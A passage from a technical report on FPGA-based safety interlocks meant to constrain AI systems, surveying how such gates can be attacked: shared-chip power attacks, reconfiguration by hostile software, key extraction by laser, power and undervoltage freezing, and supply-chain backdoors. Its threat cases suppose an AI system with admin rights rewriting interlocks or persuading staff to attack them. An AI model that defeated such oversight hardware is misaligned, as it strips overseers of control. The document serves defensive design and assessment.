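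A malicious circuit in the fabric can also attack the processor on the same chip. *Breaking TrustZone memory isolation and secure boot through malicious hardware* (Gross, Jacob et al.) examines such attacks. If a gate relies on either the fabric or trusted software in that processor, both must therefore be trustworthy.

### When other circuits share the FPGA

A large FPGA has room for several users. A cloud company could rent half of the fabric to one customer and half to another, with no wires between the two circuits. The circuits would still share a power supply, which is enough for one to affect the other.

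HSToday's *Researchers Discover Vulnerability in Cloud Hardware’s ‘Lego Bricks’* describes work by Dennis Gnad and Jonas Krautter of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They found that one user of a shared chip can spy on another, and even break the other's encryption, by using a circuit to measure changes in the chip's power consumption. A user can also design a circuit to cause such changes, which can distort the other user's calculations or crash the whole chip.

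Spying is a minor problem for a motor gate with a public rule, unless the gate holds a secret key. Distorted calculations are more serious, and a voltage drop can cause them by slowing the circuit's signals. In a gate that runs at 40 megahertz, the comparator has 25 nanoseconds to check whether a speed is below 300. If a voltage drop delays the result beyond that, the gate may act on a wrong result, even though its bitstream is unaltered and every signature is valid.

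To do this, the attacker needs their own circuit inside the chip. They can't add one if the approved bitstream fills the gate's FPGA and nobody else can load anything. The Karlsruhe findings therefore matter for an interlock that shares an FPGA with an accelerator or with other customers' circuits, but hardly at all for one with its own chip.

Gnad and Krautter propose limiting users' direct access to the FPGA. Gnad says it is difficult to filter out malicious users without restricting legitimate ones too much. A cloud company has to solve that problem because its business depends on sharing hardware among customers, but the owner of a safety gate can avoid it by buying a separate chip for the gate.

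A separate chip can still share a power supply with the supervised computer. The Karlsruhe attacks worked from inside the FPGA, so they do not show that software on a neighbouring board could carry out the same attacks. Giving the gate its own voltage regulator and a voltage alarm is cheap enough to be worth doing before anyone shows that it could.

### Separating the gate from what it supervises

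Most of these problems disappear if the gate has its own chip, the supervised system has no way to configure it, and a physical lock protects its stored bitstream.

Putting the safety layer on its own chip separates it from untrusted processors and neighbouring circuits, but requires an extra component and adds some delay to each command. The delay is trivial for a motor but may matter for an accelerator that exchanges hundreds of gigabytes per second.

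Verifying that the configuration path has been removed is harder, because the path may not be labelled as one. The wiring diagram may show only a line for commands between the computer and the gate, while a maintenance controller on the same board connects to both the office network and the FPGA's programming port. The assessor should start at the chip's configuration port and memory, follow every connection outwards, and list every computer that can reach them, including those that can do so only during an update.

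If updates have to pass through the supervised computer, signatures can prevent it from forging an update, though it can still delay or lose one. This is a reasonable compromise for some products, but the gate's safety then depends on the configuration engine, and the engines in several widely used chips have accepted files they should have rejected.

A physical write lock does not depend on the engine. Many flash memory chips have a pin that blocks writing, and the board's designer can connect it to a switch inside the cabinet. When the switch is locked, no command from the computer can change the stored file, whatever privileges the attacker has. This would probably have stopped the software attack on Cisco's anchor.

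The lock needs testing, because on many flash chips the pin has no effect until someone also sets the chip's protection bits. The lock also doesn't cover the configuration port, which an attacker might use to load a circuit directly into the fabric, where it would stay until the next restart. And the lock works only if staff turn the switch back to the locked position after an update, which operators of industrial safety controllers have not always done.

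The owner also can't send urgent corrections to a locked gate remotely. This hardly matters for a simple speed limit, but if a complicated rule needs fixing every month, the owner may have to accept signed remote updates and their risk.

### WADJET

El-Hadedy's WADJET, published in November 2026, is a tested gate designed on the assumption that the operating system, drivers and applications sending it work may all be hostile. El-Hadedy cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a reason not to trust software merely because it has valid credentials. The gate and the AI accelerator it protects are both in the fabric of a Zynq-7020, with the gate between the accelerator and the chip's processor. WADJET also shows how much such a gate's protection depends on who controls the configuration.

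The accelerator multiplies matrices. To run a job, software normally writes 12 values to the accelerator's control registers. These values specify where the data is, where the result should go and how large the matrices are, and the last one starts the job. The accelerator accepts each value separately and does not check whether the values belong together.

Suppose one approved job writes a small result to a small area of memory, and another writes a large result to a large area. Software could combine the first job's address with the second job's size, causing the accelerator to write far past the end of the small area. A gate that checked each value separately would allow this, because every value came from an approved job.

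WADJET therefore approves whole jobs. A separate board, called the authority, encrypts the complete list of values with a key that the software does not have, and adds an authentication tag and a sequence number. The gate holds the list until it has checked all of it. It accepts the list only if its sequence number is higher than any the gate has accepted before, records that number as used, and then itself writes the values to the accelerator. The software can withhold a job but cannot alter it or run it twice.

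El-Hadedy first compared the two approaches in a software model, using 11,000 attempts to mix two approved jobs. Checking each value separately let the accelerator start with an unapproved combination in 8,000 of them. In the other 3,000, the mixture happened to match an approved job. The whole-job check released nothing in any of the 11,000 attempts.

On the real chip, El-Hadedy ran a small language model 100 times. Each run needed 210 jobs, and the gate released all 21,000. It released none of 14,700 altered or repeated jobs and accepted a fresh approved job after every rejection. The check adds about 10 microseconds per job, and the gate uses about 7% of the chip's lookup tables.

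These attempts covered only two kinds of attack, so they don't measure the chance that a clever attacker would succeed. The formal proof is stronger evidence. El-Hadedy used automated proof tools to show that, for any sequence of inputs, the gate's source code never releases a job before the tag and sequence checks have passed. El-Hadedy then introduced 12 deliberate faults one at a time, and the proof failed each time, as it should. The proof doesn't check whether the encryption circuit verifies the tag correctly, and it covers only the source code, not the finished layout on the chip.

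Both the proof and the tests apply only while the right circuit stays in the fabric. But on this family of chips, software on the processor, which WADJET treats as hostile, can reset the fabric or load a different configuration. El-Hadedy acknowledges this and says that a product must keep these controls in the processor's secure state. The prototype does not implement that restriction, so the supervised system may be able to remove the gate.

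Relying on the secure state is reasonable, since the trusted software would only have to protect a key and a few controls, not evaluate jobs. But AMD's firmware for the Zynq UltraScale+ did not distinguish between secure and non-secure callers until November 2025, so an assessor should ask for a test of the restriction on the chip in question. Moving the gate to its own chip would remove the dependence on the secure state, though the connection to the accelerator would probably be slower.

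WADJET also leaves the data unprotected. The authority decides which memory the accelerator reads, but the software writes the contents of that memory, so an approved job could run an unapproved model.

### The check in Cases A and B

In Case A, if the host computers can write to the interlocks' stored bitstreams without a signature check, an AI system with administrator rights can alter all of them.

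Moving updates to a separate network would help against the AI system, but much less against the company, which owns the building and can connect to any network in it. The regulator therefore needs updates signed with a key that the company does not hold, and preferably a write lock as well. If unlocking, updating and relocking an interlock takes ten minutes, updating all 10,000 takes about 1,667 hours of work, or 21 working days for ten technicians, which is tolerable once a year but not once a month. The regulator should send its own technicians, because otherwise each update gives the company's employees a reason to handle every interlock.

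Case B is much easier. The laboratory can use a small FPGA that has no built-in processor and nothing but the gate in its fabric. The FPGA can have its own power regulator and a write lock inside a locked cabinet. The AI system can then do little to the gate except send it motion commands.

The most likely mistake is that a technician who changes the speed limit connects the gate to the nearest laboratory computer, which the AI system controls, and leaves the cable plugged in. The technician should load bitstreams only from the separate computer that prepares them, then unplug the cable and lock the memory. If the laboratory installs a remote power switch to restart a frozen gate, the switch also has to stay off the laboratory's network. Otherwise the AI system could use the switch to stop the arm while it is holding something dangerous.

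## Judging attacks by someone with the chip in hand

Unplugged cables and a write lock keep software away from the motor gate's configuration, but they do little against someone who can take the gate to a laboratory. An attacker there can measure the chip's power use, look at its circuits through the back of the silicon, or disturb its power supply until its alarms stop working. Researchers have used all of these methods to get secrets out of commercial FPGAs, in one case for about $75 per chip.

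Most of these attacks reveal information without changing the circuit. They are a serious problem for a company that wants to hide its designs, but a smaller one for the owner of a gate whose 300 limit is public. That owner mainly needs to know whether someone could use a stolen secret to load a different rule or fake an approval.

### Power use during decryption

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it is processing. In differential power analysis, an attacker records the power use while the chip decrypts many pieces of data, guesses a small part of the key, and calculates how the power use should have varied if the guess were right. The correct guess fits the recording best. A long key gives little protection because the attacker can check each part separately. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, but checking it one byte at a time takes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses.

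In *Read The Free Bitstream* (2011), Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues used power measurements from a single power-up to recover all three keys of the triple-DES encryption on Xilinx's Virtex-II Pro. Pretterhofer, in *Bitstream Encryption Vulnerabilities* (2021), says the extraction takes two to three minutes, not counting the one-time work of understanding the file format and building the measurement setup. The equipment is the kind found in an ordinary electronics laboratory.

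The Virtex-II Pro predates Xilinx's on-chip authentication, so anyone with the keys could also write an encrypted bitstream that the chip would load. Pretterhofer lists a 2016 attack, published four years before Starbleed, in which Moradi and Schneider recovered keys from Xilinx's newer 5, 6 and 7 series chips by measuring electromagnetic emissions.

In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues describe several changes Xilinx made in its UltraScale chips. The chips can authenticate the encrypted bitstream, which stops an attacker from feeding in random data to take measurements. They can also switch keys several times while loading one bitstream, so each key handles too little data for an attacker's analysis to work. A counter limits how many times someone can restart the chip, and the chip can erase its battery-backed key when the count runs out.

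Someone who can restart the chip may be able to use up the count on purpose. A safety gate that accepts only encrypted files would then stay off until a technician reloaded the key. The owner of a cooling pump might therefore prefer to leave the counter disabled and rely on signatures.

These protections cover only the configuration engine, so a designer who builds another encryption circuit in the fabric has to protect it separately. *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA* (Waszkiewicz, 2026) tested such a circuit on an Artix-7, a 7-Series chip. The test compares measurements taken while the circuit encrypts one fixed input with those taken while it encrypts random inputs. If nothing leaked, the two sets would look alike. With 20,000 measurements per configuration, they differed significantly at 84 points in the power recordings and 10 in the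 electromagnetic ones, and the circuit failed the international standard for such tests.

Failing the test shows that information leaks, but not how long it would take to recover a key. The leak is still a concern for designs like WADJET, whose gate uses a secret key to check each approved job, because someone who obtained that key could approve jobs without modifying the bitstream.

### Light reflected from the back of the chip

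Chip makers use laser microscopes to find faults in finished chips. Silicon lets infrared light through, so the microscope can shine an infrared laser through the back of the chip onto the transistors. The reflected light changes slightly when a transistor switches. Many modern FPGAs sit upside down in their packages, often with the back of the silicon exposed, so an attacker may not have to cut or polish anything.

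Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, used this technique on the bitstream encryption of a commercial FPGA, which Pretterhofer identifies as a Kintex-7. They read the data from the wires that carry the decrypted bitstream, without looking for the key. Locating and understanding the relevant circuits took less than ten working days, and capturing the raw data took 43 minutes. The chip's small transistors did not protect it, even though its features are 28 nanometres wide and the microscope could resolve only about 1 micrometre, some 36 times as much.

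On a 7-Series chip, the decrypted file also contains the authentication key, so an owner should not rely on the authentication check once someone has read the file. Tajik and colleagues did not forge a bitstream, and a forger would still need a way to encrypt one.

UltraScale's restart counter also helps against optical probing, which needs many repeated measurements. The 7-Series chips are still exposed, and researchers reported two more optical leaks from them in 2026.

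One attack exploits a safety feature of 7-Series chips, which can repeatedly read their own configuration memory and verify a checksum to catch bits flipped by radiation. In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) observed the unencrypted data during these checks and reconstructed the complete netlist of an encrypted design. They could not recover data that changes while the circuit runs, because the check does not cover it. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) credits a different group with reporting a leak from the same feature and places the attack outside the threat model for the 7-Series.

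The owner of a motor gate should probably leave this feature on. It may detect a flipped bit that would raise the speed limit from 300 to 812, and it reveals only a design the owner could have published anyway. The choice is harder if the design contains a secret key.

The other leak is through the internal configuration port, which a running circuit can use to change the fabric. An attacker with a failure-analysis microscope and unrestricted access to the back of the silicon could read parts of a bitstream as they cross the port during partial reconfiguration. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2 September 2026) reports that a researcher demonstrated this on an Artix-7. The attack defeats the secrecy of designs that decrypt bitstreams in the fabric. AMD believes that other 7-Series and Zynq-7000 chips used this way have the same weakness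 in principle.

The replaceable decryption engine built on the Zynq-7000 is a design of this kind, so it wouldn't hide the decrypted data from a microscope. A speed gate that never uses partial reconfiguration doesn't send its rule through this port.

AMD tells 7-Series customers not to rely on its guarantees of bitstream secrecy once someone else physically has the chip. For customers at higher risk, it suggests coatings that make the silicon harder to reach, and tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. The advice is clear and useful, but it came late for customers who had already bought the chips to keep a design secret from whoever held them. It covers only secrecy, so buyers would need to ask AMD separately whether an attacker who has the chip can also make it accept a false bitstream.

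Another possible defence is to detect the laser used for optical probing. *LaserEscape* (2024) describes a 28-nanometre FPGA that does this and responds by moving the sensitive circuit out of the microscope's view, or by changing how its logic works, without interrupting operation. This may suit a device that has to keep a secret and stay running. But it requires partial reconfiguration, so using it on a gate would add a way to rewrite the circuit in order to hide something that may not need to be secret.

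### Reading a key while the chip is off

Sensors and counters work only while the chip has power. Lohrke and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can read a battery-backed key from an UltraScale chip that is switched off.

The chip needs a small current from the battery to keep its key stored. When a laser warms one transistor in the key memory, that current changes slightly, and the pattern of changes across a memory cell depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. Scanning the laser over the whole memory produces an image of the key. Lohrke and colleagues wrote software to interpret the image, and it read every bit correctly in tests on seven keys, five of them random.

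Finding the memory and working out which cell held which bit took about seven hours. After that, reading a key took less than 15 minutes. A suitable microscope with an operator cost about $300 an hour to rent, so Lohrke and colleagues estimated that developing the attack would cost $2,100 and reading each further key would cost $75. An attacker who couldn't rent a microscope could build or buy a simpler system for tens of thousands of dollars.

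The attack was easier than the chip's 20-nanometre technology suggests. Each cell in the key memory has nearly a hundred times the area that Lohrke and colleagues expected for such a chip, probably because the designers wanted the cells to be reliable and use little current. The battery line also has little electrical noise, because almost nothing else draws power from it.

Lohrke and colleagues told Xilinx about the weakness in December 2017. They also built a prototype defence that adds random noise to the battery current. At its stronger setting, the noise hid the key memory completely, even with more laser power and repeated scans. They calculated that a small battery would still last about eleven years with the chip unplugged, not counting the power needed to generate the noise. An attacker could remove a circuit placed on the board, so the defence would have to be inside the chip, where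 only the vendor can add it.

Keeping the key in fuses avoids this measurement, but an attacker with an electron microscope can read fuses after thinning the silicon. Some newer chips encrypt the stored key with a wrapping key, which adds a step for the attacker. Lohrke and colleagues warn that a laser may also be able to read the memory circuits some of these chips use to derive the wrapping key, but only if the attacker can halt the chip during the short time those circuits are active.

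### Chypnosis

An attacker who can stop a chip's clock can read the values in its registers, the small memories that hold the data a circuit is using. Reading them takes much longer than a clock cycle, so the clock has to stay stopped to keep the values from changing. Designers therefore add sensors that detect a stopped clock or an abnormal voltage and trigger a circuit that wipes the secrets.

Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2026), in *Chypnosis*, found a way to stop the chip before the wipe could happen. They released it as a preprint in 2025, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it for 2026. The name combines "chip" and "hypnosis", according to one of the researchers in Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips*.

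When the supply voltage falls far enough, transistors can no longer switch and the clock stops. Memory cells need less voltage to keep their contents than logic needs to operate, so at voltages in between, the chip stops but keeps its data. A slow drop into this range sets off the alarms. Mitard and colleagues dropped the voltage so quickly that the circuits meant to wipe the data stopped before they could respond. The chip stayed frozen while the researchers held the voltage there, and it carried on from where it had stopped when they restored the voltage.

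They defeated several kinds of sensor, which failed at different points:

| Protection | Chip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two published clock sensors built in the fabric | AMD Kintex-7 | Both raised an alarm, but the wipe needed a clock pulse that never came |
| Built-in voltage monitor | AMD 7-Series | No alarm, at any clock speed tested |
| Built-in anti-tamper module with voltage and clock warnings | Microchip PolarFire SoC | No warning and no erasure when the attack succeeded, which it did less often at higher clock speeds |

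Mitard and colleagues then attacked OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, the component a computer relies on to check its software and protect its keys. OpenTitan has an alert handler that can reset the chip or erase keys when a sensor reports tampering. The researchers set it to respond directly in hardware, which can take as few as four clock cycles, and connected it to AMD's voltage monitor. The attack still prevented the response. They ran OpenTitan on an FPGA, so this does not prove that a chip manufactured to the OpenTitan design would fail the same way. They note that FPGAs may be more vulnerable because of their larger electrical capacitance, though the built-in sensors they defeated on both vendors' chips were fixed circuits.

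An attacker who freezes the chip gains time but still has to read the data. Mitard and colleagues could tell with a laser microscope whether a test register held a 0 or a 1. They also recovered one byte of a key from OpenTitan's encryption circuit using impedance analysis, which sends radio signals into the chip's power wiring and measures the reflections. The circuit splits every key bit into three random shares, so one share alone reveals nothing. The researchers read all 24 shares of the byte and recombined them.

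To do this, they first had to take 20,000 measurements with known data. They did not extract a whole key, or any key that protects a bitstream, and they do not give the total time for an attack. They argue that an attacker could repeat the process for the remaining bytes, since a frozen chip keeps its data indefinitely. That seems likely, but would take more work. The attacker also has to modify the circuit board to control the chip's power supply. The radio instruments are standard, and a laser microscope rents for a few hundred dollars an hour.

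The proposed countermeasure wipes the registers through a separate reset line, which takes effect immediately and doesn't use the clock. Mitard and colleagues found that these resets worked even at the reduced voltage.

But setting every register to 0 would create another leak, because the power used would reveal how many had held a 1. The researchers therefore store each secret bit in a pair of registers, with the bit in one and its opposite in the other, in random order. The wipe always sets the left register to 0 and the right one to 1. Either both registers change or neither does, and because the order is random, which of these happens doesn't depend on the secret bit.

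Mitard and colleagues built this defence on AMD and Microchip chips, and it stopped the attack on both. On a small encryption circuit, it raised the number of lookup tables from 1,387 to 4,075 and cut the maximum clock speed from about 197 megahertz to 151. The earlier clock sensor, which the attack had defeated, already needed most of the extra logic. The loss of speed would not be a problem for a gate running at 40 megahertz.

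### How AMD and Microchip responded

Mitard and colleagues reported the attack to AMD, Microchip and the OpenTitan project on 7 June 2025. Both chip companies published responses that September recommending that customers build a clock monitor and a clock-independent reset into their own designs.

AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* says the company believes the Kintex-7 and Artix-7 are affected. As of its December 2025 revision, the page still listed twelve other product lines, including UltraScale+ and Versal, as under investigation. AMD believes the countermeasure can work but has not confirmed it. It also points out that a well-designed system keeps keys in registers only briefly, which gives an attacker less time to freeze the chip at the right moment. That advice suits a key the circuit uses once at start-up, but not one that a gate needs all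 day to check approvals.

Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) confirms that the PolarFire SoC is affected, but rates the chance of someone extracting bitstream keys during programming as extremely low. A PolarFire chip keeps its configuration in flash memory, so it decrypts a bitstream only when someone programs it, not at every start. Microchip says programming is rare and usually happens in a trusted place. The chip also derives its bitstream keys in several layers from a root key, which comes from the chip's physical irregularities. At publication, Microchip was still assessing what the attack meant for bitstream security.

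The argument is reasonable for the motor gate, which a technician might program twice in its life, but it depends on the owner controlling when and where programming happens. In Case A, the AI company has the interlocks in its own building, so the regulator can't assume the place is trusted.

The only repair either response offers for chips already in use is to add the countermeasure to the customer's circuit. For a gate, someone has to redesign the circuit, then approve and load a new bitstream.

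### Getting past the countermeasure with cold

The countermeasure lasted about a year. In September 2026, Dana, Butler and colleagues, including some of the Chypnosis researchers, defeated it by cooling the chip first (*Chypothermia*, 2026).

The sensor detects a stopped clock by timing signals through a chain of logic cells. In many modern chips, these cells slow down in the cold, so the sensor responds more slowly. Dana and colleagues ran OpenTitan with the new countermeasure on a Spartan-7, another member of the 7-Series. At room temperature, the sensor detected the voltage drop and the circuit wiped the key. When they cooled the chip, but not below the limit set for its temperature alarm, the sensor did not respond and the key survived. They confirmed this by waking the chip and reading the registers through their test setup, but did not extract the key by laser or radio.

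The researchers also poured liquid nitrogen on three chips from AMD and Microchip. On all three, the clock circuits or their sensors stopped working while the digital circuits kept their data. The temperature sensor on Microchip's PolarFire gave impossible readings after the chip warmed up again, without setting off its high-temperature alarm. A buyer should therefore ask how a chip's temperature sensor behaves outside its normal range.

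Dana and colleagues surrounded the sensor with 1,500 small oscillators that heat it when the chip gets too cold, and the sensor detected the attack again. The oscillators take up about 4,500 lookup tables. They also raise the power use of the chip's core from 30 to 323 milliwatts, but only in the cold. The result also depends on the chip. Some circuits speed up in the cold, and on the 7-Series the effect varies with the sensor's position.

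Dana and colleagues reported this to AMD and Microchip in June 2026. The heater is a sensible repair, but this is the second time someone has defeated a published clock sensor by changing a condition its designers had not tested. A buyer can expect a sensor inside the chip to make an attack harder, but shouldn't count on it to destroy a secret in time.

A frozen gate is less of a problem for the motor if the motor turns only while the gate keeps sending pulses, because freezing the chip stops the pulses.

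### When a stolen secret lets someone change the rule

| Attack | Access | Equipment | Time | Secrecy lost | Authenticity lost | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power analysis, Virtex-II Pro | Board, during start-up | Electronics laboratory | 2 to 3 minutes after setup | Bitstream keys | Yes, as the chip had no separate authentication | Newer chips with authentication and changing keys |
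| Optical probing, Kintex-7 | Back of the chip, during start-up | Failure-analysis microscope | Under 10 working days | Decrypted bitstream | Not shown, but the file contains the authentication key | Restart counter, enclosure |
| Thermal laser, UltraScale | Back of the chip, switched off | Failure-analysis microscope | 7 hours to develop, then under 15 minutes per key | Bitstream key | Yes, unless the chip enforces signatures | Enforced encryption and signatures |
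| Chypnosis, 7-Series and PolarFire SoC | Board's power supply and the chip | Radio instruments or failure-analysis microscope | No total given | Register contents | Not for the bitstream | Reset without a clock, heated sensor, enclosure |
| Internal port probing, Artix-7 | Back of the chip, during partial reconfiguration | Failure-analysis microscope | Not stated by AMD | Decrypted partial bitstream | Not shown | No partial reconfiguration, enclosure |

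All five attacks reveal secrets, but none directly changes the circuit in the fabric. The attacker can change the rule only if the gate also uses the secret for authentication.

This is the case when one shared key both decrypts and authenticates the bitstream. If an UltraScale gate has a public design and enforces both encryption and signatures, the $75 attack would reveal only that design.

Hiding the key is a poor substitute for enforcing signatures. UltraScale chips can store the key in a scrambled form that only chips of the same family can unscramble. Lohrke and colleagues explain that a thief who reads the scrambled key can't decrypt the design, but can copy the key and the encrypted bitstream to another chip in the family, which will run the same circuit. A copy of the motor gate would have the same speed limit. But an attacker who holds the original chip could clear its key and load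 their own bitstream, unless the owner has set the chip to accept only signed bitstreams. This setting can make start-up take up to three times as long and rules out partial reconfiguration, but neither matters much for a speed gate.

Signing the bitstream doesn't protect the keys that the running circuit uses. If the gate checks the operator's approvals with a shared secret, someone who reads the secret can approve anything without changing the approved rule. The designer can avoid this by having the operator's device sign each approval with a private key and giving the gate only the public key.

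A gate that has to prove its identity must hold a secret. In Case A, the regulator might ask each interlock for a signed report of its configuration. If the AI company extracted an interlock's signing key, it could produce signed reports from a substitute device that doesn't enforce the rule. Secrecy is therefore part of the safety case for this use. If an FPGA's vendor doesn't guarantee secrecy against someone who physically has the chip, the FPGA is a bad place to keep the key unless something else protects it.

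The published costs would not deter the company in Case A. If the interlocks kept their keys in memory like UltraScale's, reading 2,000 of them at $75 each would cost $150,000. At 15 minutes each, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 working days with one microscope. Carrying 2,000 interlocks to a laboratory and back without the regulator finding out might be harder. If all the interlocks shared one key, the company would need to read only one chip, for about $2,200 including the development work. Giving each interlock its own key is therefore worth the record-keeping.

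Case B needs much less. Neither the visitor with ten minutes and hand tools nor the technician with an hour can carry out any of these attacks. The AI system can't put the chip under a microscope, although it might persuade someone to do so. The laboratory's threat statement already excludes attackers who can open chips, and its gate can work without any secret worth stealing. The technician who wants the robot arm to move faster doesn't need to read a key, because running a wire around the gate would be much quicker.

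## Checking the supply chain before installation

A motor gate can arrive with its seals intact and still have the wrong speed limit if someone altered it before it was sealed. By then a vendor has designed the chip, a factory has made it, software has turned source code into a bitstream, and an assembler has soldered the chip to a board. A buyer can check some of these stages well but can hardly check others at all.

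| Stage | Who could alter the gate | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The vendor's engineers, or suppliers of circuits inside the chip | The vendor's written answers about test functions, and independent tests of the chip |
| Fabrication | Factory staff | A few sample chips, by taking them apart |
| Design tools | The vendor's programmers, or anyone who can replace the software on the engineer's computer | The software's published fingerprint, and a second build of the bitstream |
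| Bought-in circuit blocks | The block's author | The source code, if the seller provides it |
| Board assembly | The assembler, or a dealer in counterfeit chips | The board, against a trusted sample |
| Shipping | Couriers and warehouse staff | Numbered seals, and the board again on arrival |

### The ProASIC3 dispute

The ProASIC3, the flash-based FPGA whose protected design two researchers read out in 2012, is the best-known case of a chip with features its customers had not been told about. Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Actel stated in its documentation that configuration files "cannot be read back via JTAG or any other method".

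Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, found that the ProASIC3 chip's JTAG controller had undocumented functions, which a secret key unlocked. Anyone with the key could read the configuration and reprogram protected parts of the chip. The researchers needed access to the programming port, two weeks to scan the chip and about a day to extract the key. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, says the parts for this kind of measuring equipment cost under $100. Skorobogatov and Woods also reported that the same key worked on every ProASIC3 and on three related families, so an attacker would need to extract it only once.

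Skorobogatov and Woods called this a backdoor. Some blogs blamed Chinese manufacturers, which the researchers say they never did.

Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). It said the researchers were describing a factory test facility that it had disabled in all shipped chips, and that nobody could enter this facility on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree* reported that the company could not confirm the key extraction because it lacked the researchers' equipment. The researchers answered that the passcode protected these functions only if the customer also set a special fuse, which Microsemi had not told customers about, and that they could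 extract the passcode within hours.

Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) argued for a more innocent explanation. Engineers build in debugging functions to test a product and often forget to disable them before shipping. In a passage reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), the blog suggests that Actel may have bought the JTAG circuit ready-made without knowing everything it did. Its author was willing to bet, though, that the company knew about the function and considered it a debugging feature, and thought it highly improbable that the factory had added something so complex.

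Skorobogatov and Woods argue that the function was no accident because Actel's own design software refers to it as part of the chip's security scheme. This is good evidence that Actel's engineers knew about the function, but not that they had bad intent, since engineers also add test functions on purpose. Woods's company owned the patented scanning technique and had a commercial interest in a dramatic finding. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had confirmed the function was the factory test interface, so a leftover test feature seems the more likely explanation.

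That does not excuse the documentation. In a follow-up post, Errata Security accused both sides of dishonesty and criticised Microsemi for ignoring that the researchers had read back a configuration the company said nobody could read.

Actel's intention makes little difference to the owner of a motor gate, because anyone who can reprogram the chip can raise the speed limit. Skorobogatov says that only a new chip design can remove the weakness, and that owners of existing chips can only make the attack slower and more expensive. They should therefore keep everyone away from the programming port. A buyer of any FPGA should ask which test functions remain in shipped chips, what unlocks them, and whether the same key works on every chip.

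### Trojans added at the factory

FPGAs resist factory Trojans to some extent because the factory does not know what circuit the chip will hold. A factory that makes a custom speed-gate chip has the layout of the comparator and could alter it to let certain commands through. With an FPGA, the factory has only a grid of similar cells and does not know which ones will hold the comparator, or whether the chip will end up in a motor gate or a television. Varying the layout after delivery, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for flexHEG, makes guessing even harder.

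*DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a guide from the US National Security Agency, uses the term "blind attacks" for attacks that are hard to target precisely or whose outcome is hard to control. Most changes made to an FPGA's fabric at the factory would be blind in this sense.

The argument doesn't work for the parts of the chip that do the same job whatever circuit is in the fabric, such as the configuration engine, the JTAG controller and the key memory. Someone who weakened the configuration engine's signature check at the factory would not need to know anything about motors, and could choose a target years later. The hidden functions in the ProASIC3 were in a fixed part of this kind. The output pins are also a partial exception, since an attacker who has seen the board's wiring diagram knows which pin controls the motor.

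The factory's ignorance of the design does not protect against malicious design tools. The tools process the finished design, decide which cells will hold the comparator and write the bitstream, so they have all the information the factory lacks. Choosing an FPGA therefore moves some of the risk from the factory to the design software. This is probably a good trade for a small gate if someone checks the software, because a buyer can check software more cheaply than silicon.

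### Design tools and bought-in blocks

Duncan and colleagues recommend comparing downloaded design software with a fingerprint published by the vendor. This catches a copy that someone altered on its way to the engineer, but not a change made at the vendor before it computed the fingerprint. Rebuilding the bitstream on a second computer can expose tampering on the first, but if both computers run the same malicious tool, they may produce the same malicious file.

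One defence is to have the tools place the circuit at random, so that a malicious tool cannot predict the layout it needs for a useful attack. Others can then reproduce the bitstream only if the owner records the random choices. A second defence is to check with separate software that the finished circuit does the same thing as the source code. Designers can also fill the unused cells with a dummy circuit that they can test, which leaves less room for a Trojan.

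Tools can introduce weaknesses by accident. Duncan and colleagues give the example of an encryption program that is secure when written in the C language but leaks information after a tool turns it into hardware.

A speed gate doesn't need purchased circuit blocks. An interlock on a network link, as in Case A, probably needs blocks for the network connection and the encryption, which its designer may buy from other companies. Vendors' software lets these companies encrypt their blocks to prevent copying. A designer who uses an encrypted block adds a circuit to the interlock without being able to read it. The regulator should refuse such blocks unless the seller lets an independent reviewer read the source code.

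Testing the finished gate catches crude alterations. If a speed command is a 16-bit number, there are 65,536 possible commands, and a gate that handles one every 25 nanoseconds can process them all in less than two milliseconds. But a Trojan might activate only after a particular sequence of commands. Trying every sequence of two takes a few minutes, while trying every sequence of four would take more than 14,000 years.

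A reviewer can learn more by looking for logic that rarely switches during tests, since a Trojan has to stay inactive most of the time to avoid discovery. Large designs also contain plenty of legitimate logic that is rarely active, but a speed gate is small enough for its designer to explain every rarely active cell.

### Taking bitstreams and chips apart

Checking the source code does not catch later changes to the bitstream. Duncan and colleagues credit a 2013 study with first showing that an attacker can add a Trojan directly to an unencrypted bitstream. A buyer might therefore want to convert the bitstream back into a netlist and compare it with the approved design.

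Public research offers limited help. *SoK*, the March 2026 survey of hardware reverse engineering, found no publicly available, peer-reviewed academic tool that can recover an arbitrary netlist from an FPGA bitstream. Several studies claim to have decoded a bitstream format perfectly but tested this only on tiny circuits, in one case a 3-bit adder. The only usable public tools come from open-source projects such as Project X-Ray and IceStorm, and these are incomplete. *SoK* also tried to reproduce the main results of all 30 sets of published tools and data in its collection of 187 papers, and succeeded with seven.

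These limits matter less to a buyer who has not yet chosen a chip. A speed gate fits in almost any FPGA, so its designer can pick one whose bitstream format outsiders have largely documented.

Checking the silicon is harder because an inspector has to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and use software to join the images and trace the wires. The equipment can cost millions of dollars. Dust or uneven polishing can hide part of the circuit, so a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip. Most published work covers chips with features between 180 and 28 nanometres, which includes the 7-Series but not the 20-nanometre UltraScale. Only four of the surveyed papers deal with features of 22 nanometres or smaller, and none deals with the newest type of transistor. Government laboratories may be able to do more, but a buyer can't assume that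 a private laboratory can.

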